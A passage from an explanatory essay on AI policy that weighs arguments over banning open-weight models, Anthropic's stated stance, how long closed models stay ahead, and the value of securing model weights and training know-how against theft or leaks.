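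These are arguments against banning open-weight models, and a company can accept them while still guarding its own weights. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but points out that it is hard to apply safeguards to open models or monitor their use. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, Amodei wants export controls on chips and mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in such rules, although OpenAI has a similar business and signed the letter.

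The main reply to the doubters is that the most dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in closed models. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities. Even a few months' lead gives defenders time to prepare. Supporters of open models sometimes answer that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* (Revell, 2026) reports that Amodei disputes that this is always true. Which side benefits more probably depends on how quickly people fix their systems.

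The short lead therefore makes weight security less valuable but also easier to achieve, because a defence only has to slow the theft until the model is out of date. If the 200-day delay that Rinberg and colleagues estimate held for a leading model, it would be longer than the three-month overall lead over open-weight models and would roughly match the longer lead in cybersecurity. Strict security is most useful for a company's newest and most dangerous models, and adds little once an open-weight model has overtaken them.

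Guarding the weights also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can pass on some valuable techniques in a short conversation, which no limit on outgoing data would prevent. A rival would still have to pay for its own training run, so this kind of leak does harm more slowly than a theft of weights, but it could shorten the lead that weight security is meant to protect.
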